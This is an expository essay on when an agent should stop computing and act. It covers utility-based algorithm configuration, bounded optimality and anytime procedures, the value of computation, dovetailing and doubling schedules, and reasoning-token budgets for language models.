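A designer rarely knows an algorithm's runtime distribution, so they have to estimate its expected utility from trial runs, some of which may never end. Suppose the deadline averages one minute and a run that takes *t* minutes has a utility of *e*^(−*t*). A run still going after three minutes has a utility of at most *e*^(−3), or about 0.05, so the designer can stop it there and the error in its estimated utility will be no more than 0.05.

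Graham and colleagues turn this into a guarantee. To estimate the expected utility to within ε, with a probability of at most δ of missing that accuracy, it is enough to make

$$m = \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2}\left(\frac{2-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}\right)^{2}$$

runs and to stop each one when its utility would fall to ε/2. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is 666 runs. Under the exponential function, each run lasts at most three minutes, for a total of no more than about 33 hours. Under a Pareto function with κ₀ at one minute, each run may last 20 minutes, and the total could reach nine days. In both cases, the algorithm's average running time makes no difference, even if it is infinite.

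No such guarantee exists for average running time. Graham, Leyton-Brown and Roughgarden (2023) point out in *Utilitarian Algorithm Configuration* that an algorithm that has finished quickly on every problem so far could take so long on the next that its expected running time is arbitrarily large. Methods that promise a nearly minimal average running time must therefore specify in advance what share of runs to ignore, starting with the slowest.

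With expected utility, the designer also doesn't have to determine whether an unfinished run would ever stop, which no method can do in general. This works only because *u* falls to zero. An agent that has no deadline and loses nothing by waiting values an answer in a million years as much as one today. For that agent, the designer learns little about a run's value by stopping it after three minutes, and again has to estimate the chance that the run would finish.

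Later work uses these estimates to choose a program's settings automatically. *Utilitarian Algorithm Configuration for Infinite Parameter Spaces* (Graham and Leyton-Brown, 2024) describes COUP, a method that keeps testing the setting with the highest plausible utility, allows longer runs when needed, and adds new settings as it goes. *Practical, Utilitarian Algorithm Configuration* (Graham, Rojas Velez and Leyton-Brown, 2025) improves COUP and compares it with SMAC, a widely used tuning program that, unlike COUP, offers no guarantees. The comparison covered 80 combinations of a solver and a problem set. After four days, the results were within 10% of each other in 71 cases, SMAC was ahead in five and COUP in four, so COUP's guarantees came with little loss of performance in practice.

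### When the choice of utility changes the winner

The choice of utility function can change which algorithm is best. Graham and colleagues compared 972 settings of the solver minisat on 20,118 problems. They found the best setting for each of four utility functions and scored it under the other three. A user whose true utility function was the straight line got only 66% of the attainable utility from the setting that was best for the exponential function. The user lost less than 3% when the straight line was confused with the Pareto function. They also rescored one track of the 2021 SAT Competition, and each utility function gave a different top three.

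Graham and colleagues recomputed the 2023 competition's scores with a penalty factor of 2 and different cutoffs. The official winner leads for cutoffs above about 1,000 seconds, but the solver that officially came fourth is best for shorter ones. Changing the penalty factor at the official cutoff of 5,000 seconds doesn't change the winner. For a user who doesn't know whether the cutoff will be above or below 1,000 seconds, the fourth-placed solver is the safer choice, because it is never far behind, whereas the official winner can do much worse when time is short.

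Some comparisons have the same result under every utility function. One solver dominates another if at every moment it has finished at least as large a share of the problems, and at some moment a larger share. Every user who meets the six conditions will then rank it at least as high as the other. But the 2023 winner dominated only two of its rivals, those in 8th and 16th place. It failed to dominate the 21st-placed solver only because of that solver's results in the first ten seconds, so a user who regards all runs under ten seconds as equally fast can rule that solver out as well.

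### Answers of unequal quality

A proof search and a quick rule of thumb don't give equally good answers. In an appendix, Graham and colleagues extend their theory to such cases by describing an algorithm as a distribution over pairs of a running time *t* and an answer quality *q*. The fallback action has the lowest quality, *q*₀, because the user can always take it instead of a worse answer. The utility *u*(*t*, *q*, κ) is again the probability that makes the user indifferent between an answer of quality *q* after *t* seconds and a lottery that gives the best possible answer immediately with that probability and only the fallback otherwise. The same theorem holds with suitably adjusted conditions.

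The extension shows that a common scale for speed and quality exists, but the user still has to decide how much quality to give up for a given gain in speed. Graham and colleagues concede that it adds little for this reason. The extension also assumes that the user can recognise an answer worse than the fallback. A program that returns a plausible but wrong diagnosis can leave a patient worse off than the standard treatment would, and the doctor may not notice in time.

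A designer can compare algorithms by how often each one wins, even when the quality of their answers can't be put on a common scale. Wurth, Stegherr and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Optimal Anytime Algorithms via Bayesian Racing*, compare two anytime algorithms by the probability that one has found a better solution than the other by time *t*, with a tie counting as half a win. They discard an algorithm only if a single rival beats it at every time. A method that is good early and one that is good late therefore both survive, and the user picks between them once the available time is known.

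Counting wins ignores how much an algorithm wins by. Suppose a search finds an answer worth 10 in 40% of cases and otherwise finds nothing, while a quick rule always gives an answer worth 1. Once both have used their time, the rule wins 60% of the comparisons, although the search is worth 4 on average. Wurth and colleagues accept this limitation because the sizes of the differences are often meaningless in the problems they study. A designer who has utilities for the outcomes should compare average utilities instead.

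### Three kinds of time pressure

Russell and Subramanian assume that the designer has such utilities. They treat a decision procedure as a black box with a fixed running time *t_i* and a quality *q_i*, the expected utility of taking its recommended action immediately. An agent's program is a list of procedures to run in order. When the deadline arrives or the list ends, the agent takes the action that the highest-quality finished procedure recommends. Let *T_i* be the time at which the *i*-th procedure on the list finishes and *Q_i* the highest quality among the first *i* procedures.

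With a fixed deadline *t_d*, the value of the program is

$$V = Q_j$$

where *j* is the number of procedures that finish by *t_d*. Only the best of them counts, so the others just take up time. The best program is therefore a single procedure, the highest-quality one that fits within the deadline. Suppose the deadline is at 8 seconds and the designer has one procedure with quality 0.2 that takes 2 seconds and another with quality 0.7 that takes 7. The slower one alone is worth 0.7. If the agent runs the faster one first, the slower one would finish at 9 seconds, which is too late, and the value drops to 0.2.

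With a fixed cost *c* for each second, as when a taxi is waiting, the value of a list of *m* procedures is

$$V = Q_m - c\,T_m$$

Here too, it is best to run only the procedure with the highest *q_i* − *ct_i*, because every other procedure on the list takes time without affecting the action. Russell and Subramanian note that utility can fall at a constant rate *c* only approximately and over short times, because utilities have a finite range.

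The deadline may also be random. Let *P_d*(*t*) be the probability that it has arrived by time *t*. The value of the list is then

$$V = \sum_{i=1}^{m}\left[P_d(T_{i+1}) - P_d(T_i)\right] Q_i$$

where *P_d*(*T*_{*m*+1}) counts as 1. Each term is the probability that the deadline arrives after procedure *i* has finished but before the next one has, multiplied by the best quality available at that point. A quick procedure at the start of the list can now be worth its time, because it gives the agent something to act on if the deadline comes early.

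Russell and Subramanian's example has a deadline spread evenly over 0 to 10 seconds and three procedures with qualities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 that take 2, 5 and 7 seconds. Run in that order, they finish at 2, 7 and 14 seconds. The last can never finish in time, so the sequence is worth 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25. The 5-second procedure alone is also worth 0.25, so running all three gains nothing over it. With an evenly spread deadline, putting a quick procedure before a better one helps only if the quick one has more quality per second, and here both have 0.1. If the quick one took 1 second, the two together would be worth 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.30.

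These results depend on the agent receiving a warning when the deadline arrives, with just enough time left to act. Russell and Subramanian call this warning a herald. They don't analyse deadlines that come without warning, such as the one facing a researcher who keeps improving a paper while a rival may be about to publish.

### Choosing and ordering the procedures

A performance profile shows the quality of the action available at each moment as the agent works through its list. For a list of fixed procedures, it is a staircase that rises whenever a better procedure finishes. If the deadline is equally likely to fall anywhere in an interval starting at zero, the list's value is the staircase's average height over that interval. If one list's staircase is never below another's, that list is at least as good for every deadline distribution, much as a dominant solver is at least as good for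 every utility function.

Russell and Subramanian prove that at least one of the best lists runs its procedures in increasing order of both quality and running time. Because this fixes the order, the designer only has to decide which procedures to include, but with 40 procedures there are still 2^40, or about a trillion, possible lists. Adding a better procedure at the end never makes a list worse, because the warning interrupts it if time runs out.

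A table of partial results avoids checking them all. Number the procedures in increasing order of quality, and let *S*(*i*, *t*) be the highest value of any list that ends with procedure *i* at time *t*. Then

$$S(i,t) = \max_{k<i}\left[S(k,\,t-t_i) + (q_i - q_k)\left(1 - P_d(t)\right)\right]$$

with *k* = 0 standing for an empty list of quality 0. If procedure *i* finishes at time *t*, it raises the available quality from *q_k* to *q_i* for every deadline after *t*, and the probability of such a deadline is 1 − *P_d*(*t*). For 40 procedures that take 1 to 40 seconds, filling in the table takes on the order of a million steps.

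The method requires a known deadline distribution. *Contract Scheduling with Distributional and Multiple Advice* (2024) uses such a distribution to schedule runs of a single contract algorithm. An agent that knows nothing about the deadline can instead run the algorithm repeatedly, doubling the time allowed on each run.

Russell and Subramanian tested their lists in a simulated mail sorter. The machine reads the postal code on each letter and must send the letter to a bin before the next one arrives. They gave it 40 neural networks with running times from 1 to 40 seconds and assumed that a network running for *t* seconds reads the code correctly with probability 1 − *e*^(−0.9*t*), which is 59% for 1 second, 83% for 2 and 99% for 5. The machine could also send a letter straight to a reject bin.

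The best list and the best single network both performed best at about six letters a minute. At that rate, the list's utility was about 7% higher on the same hardware. The list rejected fewer letters because a quick network in the list had already given an answer when the next letter came early. The 7% figure depends on the assumed accuracy curve and on how the score weighs accuracy, rejections and speed.

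Two rules of thumb were less reliable. Choosing a network that finishes in time for half the letters did as well as the best single network when letters came at most 2 seconds apart on average, but far worse when the average gap exceeded 5 seconds. Choosing one that finishes in time for 90% of them did poorly for average gaps of up to 3 seconds and caught up when they exceeded 4 seconds. Russell and Subramanian also varied the spread of the gaps around an average of 20 seconds. The list performed about equally well throughout, and its lead over the best single network grew as the gaps became less regular.

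In practice, a designer has to learn the procedures and estimate their quality from experience. If each learned procedure is within ε of the best one with the same running time, and each estimate of quality is within ε_q of the truth, the resulting program is at most ε + 2ε_q worse than the best possible one. For example, if ε is 0.03 and ε_q is 0.01, the loss is at most 0.05. This result assumes known running times and a known deadline distribution, but a proof search has no known running time.

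### A quick rule and a proof search

The following example is not from the literature, and its numbers are invented. An agent's deadline is equally likely to fall at any time between 0 and 10 seconds, and the agent gets a warning when it arrives. A quick rule takes 5 seconds and gives an action of quality 0.5. A proof search finishes with probability 0.3, in which case it takes 4 seconds and gives an action of quality 1. Otherwise it never finishes, so the agent abandons it after 4 seconds. Having no answer at the deadline is worth 0.

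The rule alone is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, because half of the possible deadlines come after 5 seconds. The search alone is worth 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. If the agent searches first and uses the rule only when the search fails, the rule finishes at 9 seconds, in time for just a tenth of the deadlines. That adds 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.035, for a total of 0.215.

Running the rule first is better. If the deadline falls between 5 and 9 seconds, which has probability 0.4, the agent has the rule's answer, worth 0.5. If it falls later, which has probability 0.1, the search has had its full 4 seconds, and the expected quality is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65. The overall expected quality is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.65 = 0.265.

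If the search finishes with probability *p*, searching first is worth 0.05 + 0.55*p* and running the rule first is worth 0.25 + 0.05*p*. The two are equal at *p* = 0.4, and the agent should search first when *p* is higher. The table compares the programs for two values of *p* and adds a case in which the deadline comes without warning.

| Program | *p* = 0.3 | *p* = 0.6 | *p* = 0.3, no warning |
|---|---|---|---|
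| Rule alone | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Search alone | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| Search, then rule | 0.215 | 0.38 | 0.215 |
| Rule, then search | 0.265 | 0.28 | 0.065 |

Russell and Subramanian's result on ordering does not carry over to the case of *p* = 0.6. The search is both faster than the rule and better on average, so an agent in their model would drop the rule. Yet searching first and then running the rule is worth 0.38, while the search alone is worth 0.36. In their model, each procedure has a fixed running time, and the agent chooses between answers only by their average quality. But an agent can see when a search has failed, which is exactly when the rule is useful.

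For the same reason, a single procedure is no longer always best when the deadline is fixed. If the deadline is fixed at 10 seconds and *p* is 0.3, the agent has time for both procedures, and together they are worth 0.65, compared with 0.5 for the rule alone and 0.3 for the search alone. If there is no deadline but each second reduces the value by 0.02, searching first and running the rule only if the search fails is worth 0.65 − 0.15 = 0.50, while the rule alone is worth 0.40. The theorem would still hold if "search for 4 seconds, then use the rule if that fails" counted as one procedure, but then it would no longer help a designer decide whether to combine the two.

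Without a warning, the agent has to act before it knows that the deadline has come. An agent that runs the rule and then searches cannot act until 9 seconds, when the deadline has already passed in nine cases out of ten. The value of this program falls from 0.265 to 0.065, and the agent does better by acting on the rule's answer at 5 seconds.

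## Deciding when to stop calculating and act

An agent can decide as it calculates whether to continue, by comparing what another step is likely to gain with the time and resources that step would use. This lets the agent use what it learns while calculating, which a cutoff time fixed in advance does not.

### The value of computation

The value of computation is the expected improvement in the decision from a further step of calculation, minus the cost of that step. In the earlier choice between 0.6 for certain and the value of a binary digit of pi, knowing the digit is worth 0.2. If computing the digit costs 0.05, the value of the computation is 0.15. If the certain payment were 1.1, the value would be −0.05, because the agent would take the payment whatever the digit was.

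The idea grew out of the value of information, which is the most a person should pay to learn a fact before choosing. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) credits J. E. Matheson with extending the value of information to calculations in 1968. At about the same time, I. J. Good independently proposed controlling a chess program's search in this way. Good later used the term "type II rationality" for what Russell and Subramanian call metalevel rationality.

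In 1987 Horvitz split the value of running a program into two parts. One is what the result adds to the agent's knowledge of the problem, such as how likely each disease is. The other is the cost of getting the result, such as the delay while a patient waits or a doctor's difficulty in following the program's reasoning. When the second part can simply be subtracted from the first, the net value of spending an amount *r* of time or memory on a problem is, in the notation of Horvitz and Klein with small changes,

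$$NEVC(r) = \sum_{I'} p(I' \mid I, r)\, u_o(I') - u_o(I) - u_i(r)$$

where *I* is the present partial result, *I′* a possible later one, *u_o* the utility of acting on a result, and *u_i* the cost of the resources.

In the late 1980s Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald applied this to the individual steps of a game-playing program's calculation. Under the rule in *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* (Russell 2013, first published in 1990), the program keeps taking the step with the highest expected net value until no step's expected net value is positive, and then plays the move that looks best.

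Russell tested the rule at the board game Othello against alpha-beta search, the standard method, which looks a fixed number of moves ahead and skips lines of play that cannot affect the choice. Both programs evaluated positions in the same way. Against a search six moves deep, Russell's program won six games out of eight and examined 76,371 positions, about one sixtieth of its opponent's 4.6 million. This reduction is the main result, because eight games are too few to show which program was stronger, and Russell had adjusted how heavily his program weighed time until it played at least as well as its opponent.

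### Looking one step ahead

For a proof search, a step is another second of searching. Let *g* be the gain from having the proof instead of the current best answer, *c* the cost of a second, and *h(t)* the chance per second of finishing at time *t* if the search is still running. The one-step rule is to continue as long as

$$h(t)\,g > c$$

In an invented example, an agent's current answer is worth 0.5, a proof would be worth 1, and each second of searching reduces the payoff by 0.01. There is a 0.3 probability that the search can succeed at all, and if it can, it does so at a rate of 0.1 per second. At the start, the chance of finishing is therefore 0.03 per second. A proof would add 0.5, so the expected gain is 0.015 per second. This exceeds the loss of 0.01, so the agent begins to search.

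Every second without a proof makes it less likely that the search can succeed. After *t* seconds, the probability that it can is

$$q(t) = \frac{0.3\,e^{-0.1t}}{0.3\,e^{-0.1t} + 0.7}$$

The agent keeps calculating while 0.1 × *q(t)* × 0.5 exceeds 0.01, that is, while *q(t)* is above 0.2. After about 5.4 seconds, *q(t)* falls to 0.2, and the agent stops and acts on its current answer.

By then the agent has found a proof in one case out of eight. On average it ends up 0.012 better off than if it had acted immediately. An agent willing to search for 12 seconds would roughly break even, and one willing to search for 20 seconds would lose 0.036 on average, although it would find a proof about twice as often. If the initial probability were below 0.2, the agent should not search.

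### When one step is too short

Suppose instead that the search finishes at 100 seconds with probability 0.3 and otherwise never finishes. The chance of finishing in the first second is zero, so an agent following the one-step rule stops immediately. If each second of searching subtracts 0.01 from the payoff, stopping is right, because 100 seconds would subtract 1 and a proof adds only 0.5. But if each second subtracts 0.001, the whole search subtracts 0.1 and adds 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 on average, so the agent gives up a search with an expected net value of 0.05.

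To avoid this mistake, the agent has to compare stopping now with every plan for continuing, however long. *Learning to select computations* (2017) uses a definition of this kind, which it credits to Russell and Wefald. It defines the value of a computation as the expected improvement from running it and continuing in the best way afterwards, minus the utility lost by running the whole sequence. By this definition, the first of the 100 seconds is worth 0.05. But the definition is difficult to apply because the agent has to work out the best way to continue. In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (1989), Russell and Wefald kept the one-step assumption for their Othello program, which won easily, even though they showed that the assumption is untenable in general.

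Horvitz and Klein met the same problem with a theorem prover. It checks whether a conclusion follows from some premises by going through a finite set of possible counterexamples. If it finds a counterexample, the conclusion does not follow, and the longer it looks without finding one, the more likely the conclusion becomes. In 750 randomly generated problems, the conclusion followed 30% of the time. When it did not follow, the prover found a counterexample in the first 40% of the search in four cases out of five. If 40% of the search has turned up nothing, the probability that the conclusion follows is therefore

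$$\frac{0.3}{0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.2} \approx 0.68$$

An agent can use that probability to decide whether to act before the search finishes. Suppose it should act as if the conclusion holds only when the probability is above 0.75. The probability is still too low for that, but with a version of the prover that sorted its input first, the same share of the search gave 0.84, which is high enough.

Each of these problems had up to 3^20, or about 3.5 billion, possible counterexamples, so checking one more hardly ever changes the action. Horvitz and Klein therefore also give a formula for the value of checking many before deciding again. Their method depends on knowing what share of the search is complete. In first-order logic, which allows general statements about infinitely many objects, the number of cases can keep growing as the prover works, so the agent loses this measure of progress.

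### Choosing which simulations to run

Many programs judge an action by simulating what might follow it. A Go program, for instance, can play out the rest of the game many times, partly at random, and count the wins. Hay and colleagues model an agent that has several actions of unknown utility and can run computations, each at a cost *c*, whose results carry information about those utilities. After each result the agent either runs another computation or takes the action with the highest expected utility. If it has the results *s* so far, the value of following a policy π is

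$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}^{\pi}\left[\max_i \mu_i(S_N) - cN \,\middle|\, S_0 = s\right]$$

where *N* is the number of further computations, *S_N* the results the agent has when it stops, and *μ_i(S_N)* the expected utility of action *i* given those results.

One example shows the one-step rule failing even though every simulation is informative. Action A succeeds half the time. Action B succeeds either one third or two thirds of the time, with equal probability. The agent simulates B once and it succeeds, which raises B's expected success rate from 1/2 to 5/9. A failure in the next simulation would only make A and B equally good again. The one-step rule therefore stops, because no single further simulation can make A the better choice, although two failures in a row could. If each simulation reduces expected utility by 0.001, the one-step rule gains 0.027 over choosing without simulating,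 while an agent that continues until successes and failures differ by two gains 0.046.

Hay and colleagues prove that whenever the one-step rule would continue, the optimal policy would too, so the rule errs only by stopping too early. They also prove that stopping is optimal if the rule would stop now and in every situation that could follow. After 5.4 seconds, the first proof search meets this condition because its chance of finishing only falls from then on. The 100-second search does not meet it because the rule would continue just before the hundredth second.

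The optimal policy's expected number of computations is at most the value of knowing all the utilities exactly, divided by the cost of each computation, *c*. If that value is 0.2 and *c* is 0.001, the bound is 200 computations. In some problems, however, a single run has no upper limit. Suppose an agent simulates B until successes and failures differ by two. Each time they are level, there is a 4/9 chance that they will be level again two simulations later. (Hay and colleagues give 1/3, apparently by mistake.) The agent is still undecided after 20 simulations about three times in 10,000, and no fixed number is sure to be enough. Hay and colleagues describe this as an optimal policy that may compute forever, though by their theorem an endless run has probability zero.

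Programmers of Go-playing software had treated the choice of which moves to simulate as a bandit problem, named after slot machines, in which a player repeatedly chooses among options with unknown rewards and collects the reward from each try. Hay and colleagues object that simulating a bad move takes no more computation than simulating a good one. Bandit algorithms avoid options that look poor, which makes sense when each try has real consequences but wastes chances to learn when the tries are only simulated. They also have no rule for stopping, since they are designed for tries that go on forever.

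Standard bandit problems can be solved by scoring each option on its own record and trying the one with the highest score. Hay and colleagues show that this method does not carry over to choosing what to calculate. Suppose option X is equally likely to be worth −1.5 or 1.5, option Y is equally likely to be worth 0.25 or 1.75, and finding out either value reduces utility by 0.2. A third option has a known value. If that value is 0, the agent should look at X first, for an expected net utility of 1.05 instead of 1.01. If it is 1, the agent should look at Y first, for 1.20 instead of 1.14. X and Y are the same in both cases, so scoring each one separately cannot produce the right choice in both.

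Hay and colleagues propose a "blinkered" policy that plans any number of further simulations but considers only one action at a time. In tests with 25 actions, it clearly outperformed the one-step rule and the bandit methods. For Go, where the agent has no probabilities to start from, they used upper bounds on the value of further simulations. They modified the program Pachi to use these bounds to choose simulations of its next move, stop when the bounds fell below a threshold, and save the unused simulations for later moves. On a 9×9 board with 10,000 simulations per move, this version won 64% of games against the bandit-based version. Stopping early helped less when the program had few simulations per move, because it then chose poor moves, and when it had many, because the saved simulations were worth little.

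### Charging the agent for its program

Economists often penalize an agent for its whole program instead of for each step. In *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2018), the agent chooses a program, and the agent's utility depends on both the action the program returns and the program's complexity. Complexity can mean running time, memory, or how hard the program is to think of.

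The main example is an agent that has to say whether a number below 2^40 is prime. A correct answer earns 10 and passing earns 1, but a program that takes more than 2^20 steps, about a million, loses 10. A correct answer that comes too late is therefore worth 0, less than an immediate pass. A good program might run a quick test that is usually right and pass if the test has no answer in time.

The agent can't simply pick the best program, because it doesn't know whether the number is prime or how long each program will take. If it knew, it would choose a program that immediately prints the right answer. Halpern and colleagues therefore give the agent probabilities for both, and let it treat some mathematically impossible things as possible, such as a composite number being prime.

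Halpern and colleagues describe an informal version in which an agent is asked whether a number is prime. It wins $1,000 for a right answer, loses $1,000 for a wrong one and gets $1 for passing. They expect many agents to pass on all but simple numbers. Passing is a poor choice if the number is equally likely to be any number below 2^40, because only about 4% of those are prime. An agent that says "not prime" without calculating anything earns more than $900 on average. Passing is better only if the agent's best guess has less than a 50.05% chance of being right, as it might if whoever set the question chose a prime half the time. An agent deciding whether to stop calculating should compare continuing with giving its best guess, which may be much better than declining to answer.

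Subtracting from an agent's utility for the computation it uses also makes some information valuable that would otherwise be worthless. Suppose a secret number is locked in a safe whose combination has 40 binary digits. The first 20 digits reveal nothing about the secret, but they cut the combinations left to try from about a trillion to about a million. The same subtraction can explain why first impressions matter. If reading each piece of evidence lowers an agent's utility, the agent stops reading once it is confident enough. Two agents with slightly different starting beliefs can then read the same evidence in the same order and stop at opposite conclusions.

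### The cost of deciding how long to think

Working out how long to think also takes thought. Conlisk (1996), in *Why Bounded Rationality?*, writes *P* for the original problem, which is to choose an action *X* with a high payoff Π(*X*). If *X*(*T*) is the action that results from an effort *T*, and each unit of effort costs *C*, the problem of how much to deliberate is

$$F(P):\quad \max_T\ \mathbb{E}\left[\Pi(X(T))\right] - CT$$

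But solving *F(P)* also takes effort, which the formula leaves out. Including that effort gives a third problem, *F*²(*P*), and so on without end. Conlisk advises stopping at *F(P)* in practice, since the later problems seem too convoluted to describe anything people do. He concedes that this is a compromise, because an agent that can't solve *P* may well be unable to solve *F(P)* either. The agent might learn from experience how much effort to put in, but only if the best amount stays the same from one problem to the next.

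Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, shows that the regress of deciding how to decide does not make the idea of an optimal procedure inconsistent. Suppose an agent can take $100 or a bet that pays $200 unless a certain 500-digit number is prime. It could also test the number, or buy a book about ways of testing numbers. Each new option brings new uncertainty and new ways to resolve it. Lipman keeps adding such options and proves that the process eventually reaches a set that already contains every way of improving the choice, though this may take more steps than the infinite sequence 1, 2, 3 and so on. The agent can then choose the option that looks best to it.

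This result helps an economist describe the agent. As Lipman stresses, the agent does not go through the sequence itself. The option that looks best to the agent may be a bad one, since the agent can be wrong about its options, which include procedures that calculate forever.

In *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015) avoid the regress with an agent that never weighs the effort of calculating. It works on the original problem until it is interrupted at a moment it can't foresee, then acts on what it has, as an anytime algorithm would. To an observer, the agent appears to have balanced utility against effort. This works when the interruption comes from outside, but an agent waiting for a proof with no deadline still has to decide when to give up.

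Under bounded optimality, the standard that Russell and Subramanian propose, the designer picks the agent's program before the agent has to act. The program may include a rule for when to stop calculating, and the time that the rule takes counts against the program's score like any other delay. A one-step rule that takes a millisecond can therefore beat a perfect rule that takes a minute. The agent runs the program, so it doesn't have to decide how long to spend deciding when to stop.

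The designer must still decide when to stop looking for a better program, so the regress remains. But the designer's work does not use up the agent's time, and the effort is spread over every decision the program will make. If a week of design takes effort worth 1,000 units and improves each decision by 0.001 units, the gains equal the effort after a million decisions. A mail sorter may well make that many. For a choice that someone faces only once, moving the problem to the designer has no advantage, and Russell and Subramanian note that their standard and Good's coincide in that case.

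### The claim that all decisions are undecidable

A short forum post, *All (Non-Trivial) Decisions Are Undecidable*, argues that no algorithm can find the best choice once searching for it uses resources. It assumes that every decision procedure takes time and resources, that a Turing machine can run it, and that the agent always lacks some information that might matter. An optimal procedure *D* must therefore contain a rule *H* for when to stop. The post appeals to the logic of the halting problem to conclude that for every *D* there is a possible situation in which *H* does not stop at the ideal moment, which it equates with undecidability.

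The argument fails where it appeals to the halting problem. A problem is undecidable if no program gives the right answer in every case. Turing's proof shows how to build, for any proposed halting test, a program that the test gets wrong. The post doesn't construct such a case. Its unfavourable situation comes from the third assumption, and missing information can make any choice look wrong afterwards, such as a bet on heads when the coin lands tails, even if the problem isn't undecidable.

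The argument also changes its standard, from the best choice given what the agent knows to the best stopping point given all the facts. By the first standard, the invented proof search is a counterexample. It meets all three assumptions, since searching has a cost, a computer can do it, and the agent doesn't know whether a proof exists. Yet a pocket calculator is enough to work out that the best time to stop is after about 5.4 seconds. Hay and colleagues prove a similar result for an agent that chooses between an action of known value and one whose success rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A program can compute the optimal policy exactly, and that policy never runs more than 1/(4*c) − 3 simulations, where c is the cost of each simulation. When c is 0.001, the limit is 247.

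A commenter on the post gives a better example. A god shows the agent a random program and asks whether it halts, then sends the agent to heaven for a right answer or hell for a wrong one. No agent that is itself a program can be right about every program, so some families of decisions have no procedure that always succeeds. This doesn't show that all decisions are like that. Even here, some procedures are right more often than others, so the designer's choice of procedure still matters.

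### How long a language model should reason

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and each token (a word or piece of a word) adds cost and delay. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) measured how much the extra tokens help. The experimenters tested two models on the same problems with several reasoning budgets. If a model was about to stop early, they added the word "Wait" to make it continue, and when the budget ran out, they forced it to answer.

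For one model, R1-32B, each additional 500 tokens raised accuracy by 3.2% at first. If that means percentage points and a correct answer is worth a dollar, then under the one-step rule the model should continue as long as 500 more tokens cost less than 3.2 cents. Beyond 12,000 tokens, accuracy fell as the budget grew, so the models should have stopped even if tokens were free. Free calculation would never hurt an ideal reasoner, except where other agents react to how it thinks. Part of the drop in accuracy may come from forcing the models to continue after they had tried to finish. Accuracy on easy problems was highest with about 1,500 tokens, while the hardest problems benefited from up to about 8,000, so any single budget is wrong for many problems.

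After each step of reasoning, *OS-Pruner* (2026) compares the value of answering now with the expected value, minus a penalty for tokens, of writing another step and choosing optimally from there. The model continues only if continuing has the higher value. A simpler method stops once the model is confident enough in its answer. Suppose two unfinished pieces of reasoning each have a 60% chance of giving the right answer, and 500 more tokens would raise this to 90% for one and 61% for the other. If 500 tokens are worth five percentage points, the model should continue the first and stop the second, but a confidence threshold treats them alike. *OS-Pruner* proves that even the best such threshold can lose an arbitrarily large amount of value.

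*Settle* (2026) tests a fixed threshold on the probability that a trained model gives to ending its reasoning. When the model had to answer as soon as this probability reached 0.5, it solved 94.67% of a sample of mathematics problems, compared with 96.33% for the original model. The 95% interval for the loss runs from 0.45 to 2.90 percentage points. Whether this loss is acceptable depends on how many tokens the threshold saves and what they cost.

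A designer who doesn't know how much time the model will have can train it to do well on average over many budgets. *Optimizing Anytime Reasoning via Budget Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) describes one such method, AnytimeReasoner. Each round of training draws a budget at random and cuts the model's reasoning off at that length. A separately trained summariser then turns the unfinished reasoning into an answer, and training rewards correct answers. The model isn't told the budget in advance, so it has to work as an anytime algorithm instead of a contract algorithm. According to the paper, the model also learned to reason more efficiently without any explicit penalty for length. *Avoiding Overthinking and Underthinking* (2026) objects that AnytimeReasoner draws its budgets from the same distribution throughout training, even as the model improves.

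The length of a model's reasoning does not by itself show whether the model stopped at the right time. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) contrasts people, who often give up quickly on problems they fail to solve, with models, which can write at length and still fail. These long failures are not necessarily wasteful, because a policy that produces them may also solve hard problems that one that stops sooner would abandon. The paper proposes testing this by assigning reasoning budgets at random and measuring how the chance of success changes.

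Checking whether to stop can use up part of what stopping saves. *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) therefore counts the tokens used for reasoning, the final answer, checks on whether the reasoning is sufficient, and any temporary answers. A rule that cuts 1,000 tokens of reasoning but uses 1,200 on checks makes the model slower.

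## Dividing computing time among competing procedures

A designer who knows the deadline distribution and the quality of every procedure can work out the best order to run them in. Without that knowledge, an agent can still divide its time so that no procedure, even one that never finishes, uses up all of it. The agent gets its answer later than if it had picked the right procedure from the start. Some methods take at most four times as long, but for others the factor has hundreds of digits.

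### Dovetailing

Dovetailing means running several programs in turn, a few steps at a time. Suppose an agent doesn't know whether to search a game tree level by level or to follow each line of play to its end. The introductory text *Algorithmic Information Theory* points out that running both searches at half speed takes at most twice as long as running the faster one alone. If one of them never finishes, the agent loses only half its time to it.

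An agent can't give equal shares to infinitely many programs, because any equal share above zero would add up to more than the whole machine. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, describes a scheme by Li and Vitányi that gives program 1 every second step, program 2 every second step of those left over, and so on. The order is 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1, 4, 1, 2, 1, 3 and so on. Program *k* gets one step in 2^*k*, so if it needs *t* steps, it finishes at step

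$$2^{k-1}(2t-1)$$

which is just under 2^*k* × *t*. If program 3 needs 100 steps, it finishes at step 796, however many of the other programs run forever. But program 30 runs about a billion times slower than it would alone.

Dovetailing is a poor choice when the agent knows the running times. In the earlier invented example, with a 5-second rule, a 4-second proof search that may fail and a deadline within 10 seconds, running the rule first was worth 0.265. Dovetailing the two at half speed is worth only 0.095, because the search then takes 8 seconds to succeed, and if it fails, the rule finishes at 9 seconds. It is better to finish one procedure before starting the other, unless the agent has no idea how long the first will take.

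### The doubling schedule

*Composing Real-Time Systems* (Russell and Zilberstein, 1991) proposed the doubling schedule described earlier for contract algorithms. Under this schedule, the last finished run is always more than a quarter as long as the time elapsed.

To see why they chose doubling, suppose each run is *b* times as long as the one before. The worst moment for an interruption is just before a run ends, when the agent has spent the time but doesn't have the result. If the last finished run took *b*^*k* seconds, the next one ends at (*b*^(*k*+2) − 1)/(*b* − 1) seconds. The ratio of elapsed time to useful time is therefore at most

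$$\frac{b^{k+2}-1}{(b-1)\,b^{k}} < \frac{b^{2}}{b-1}$$

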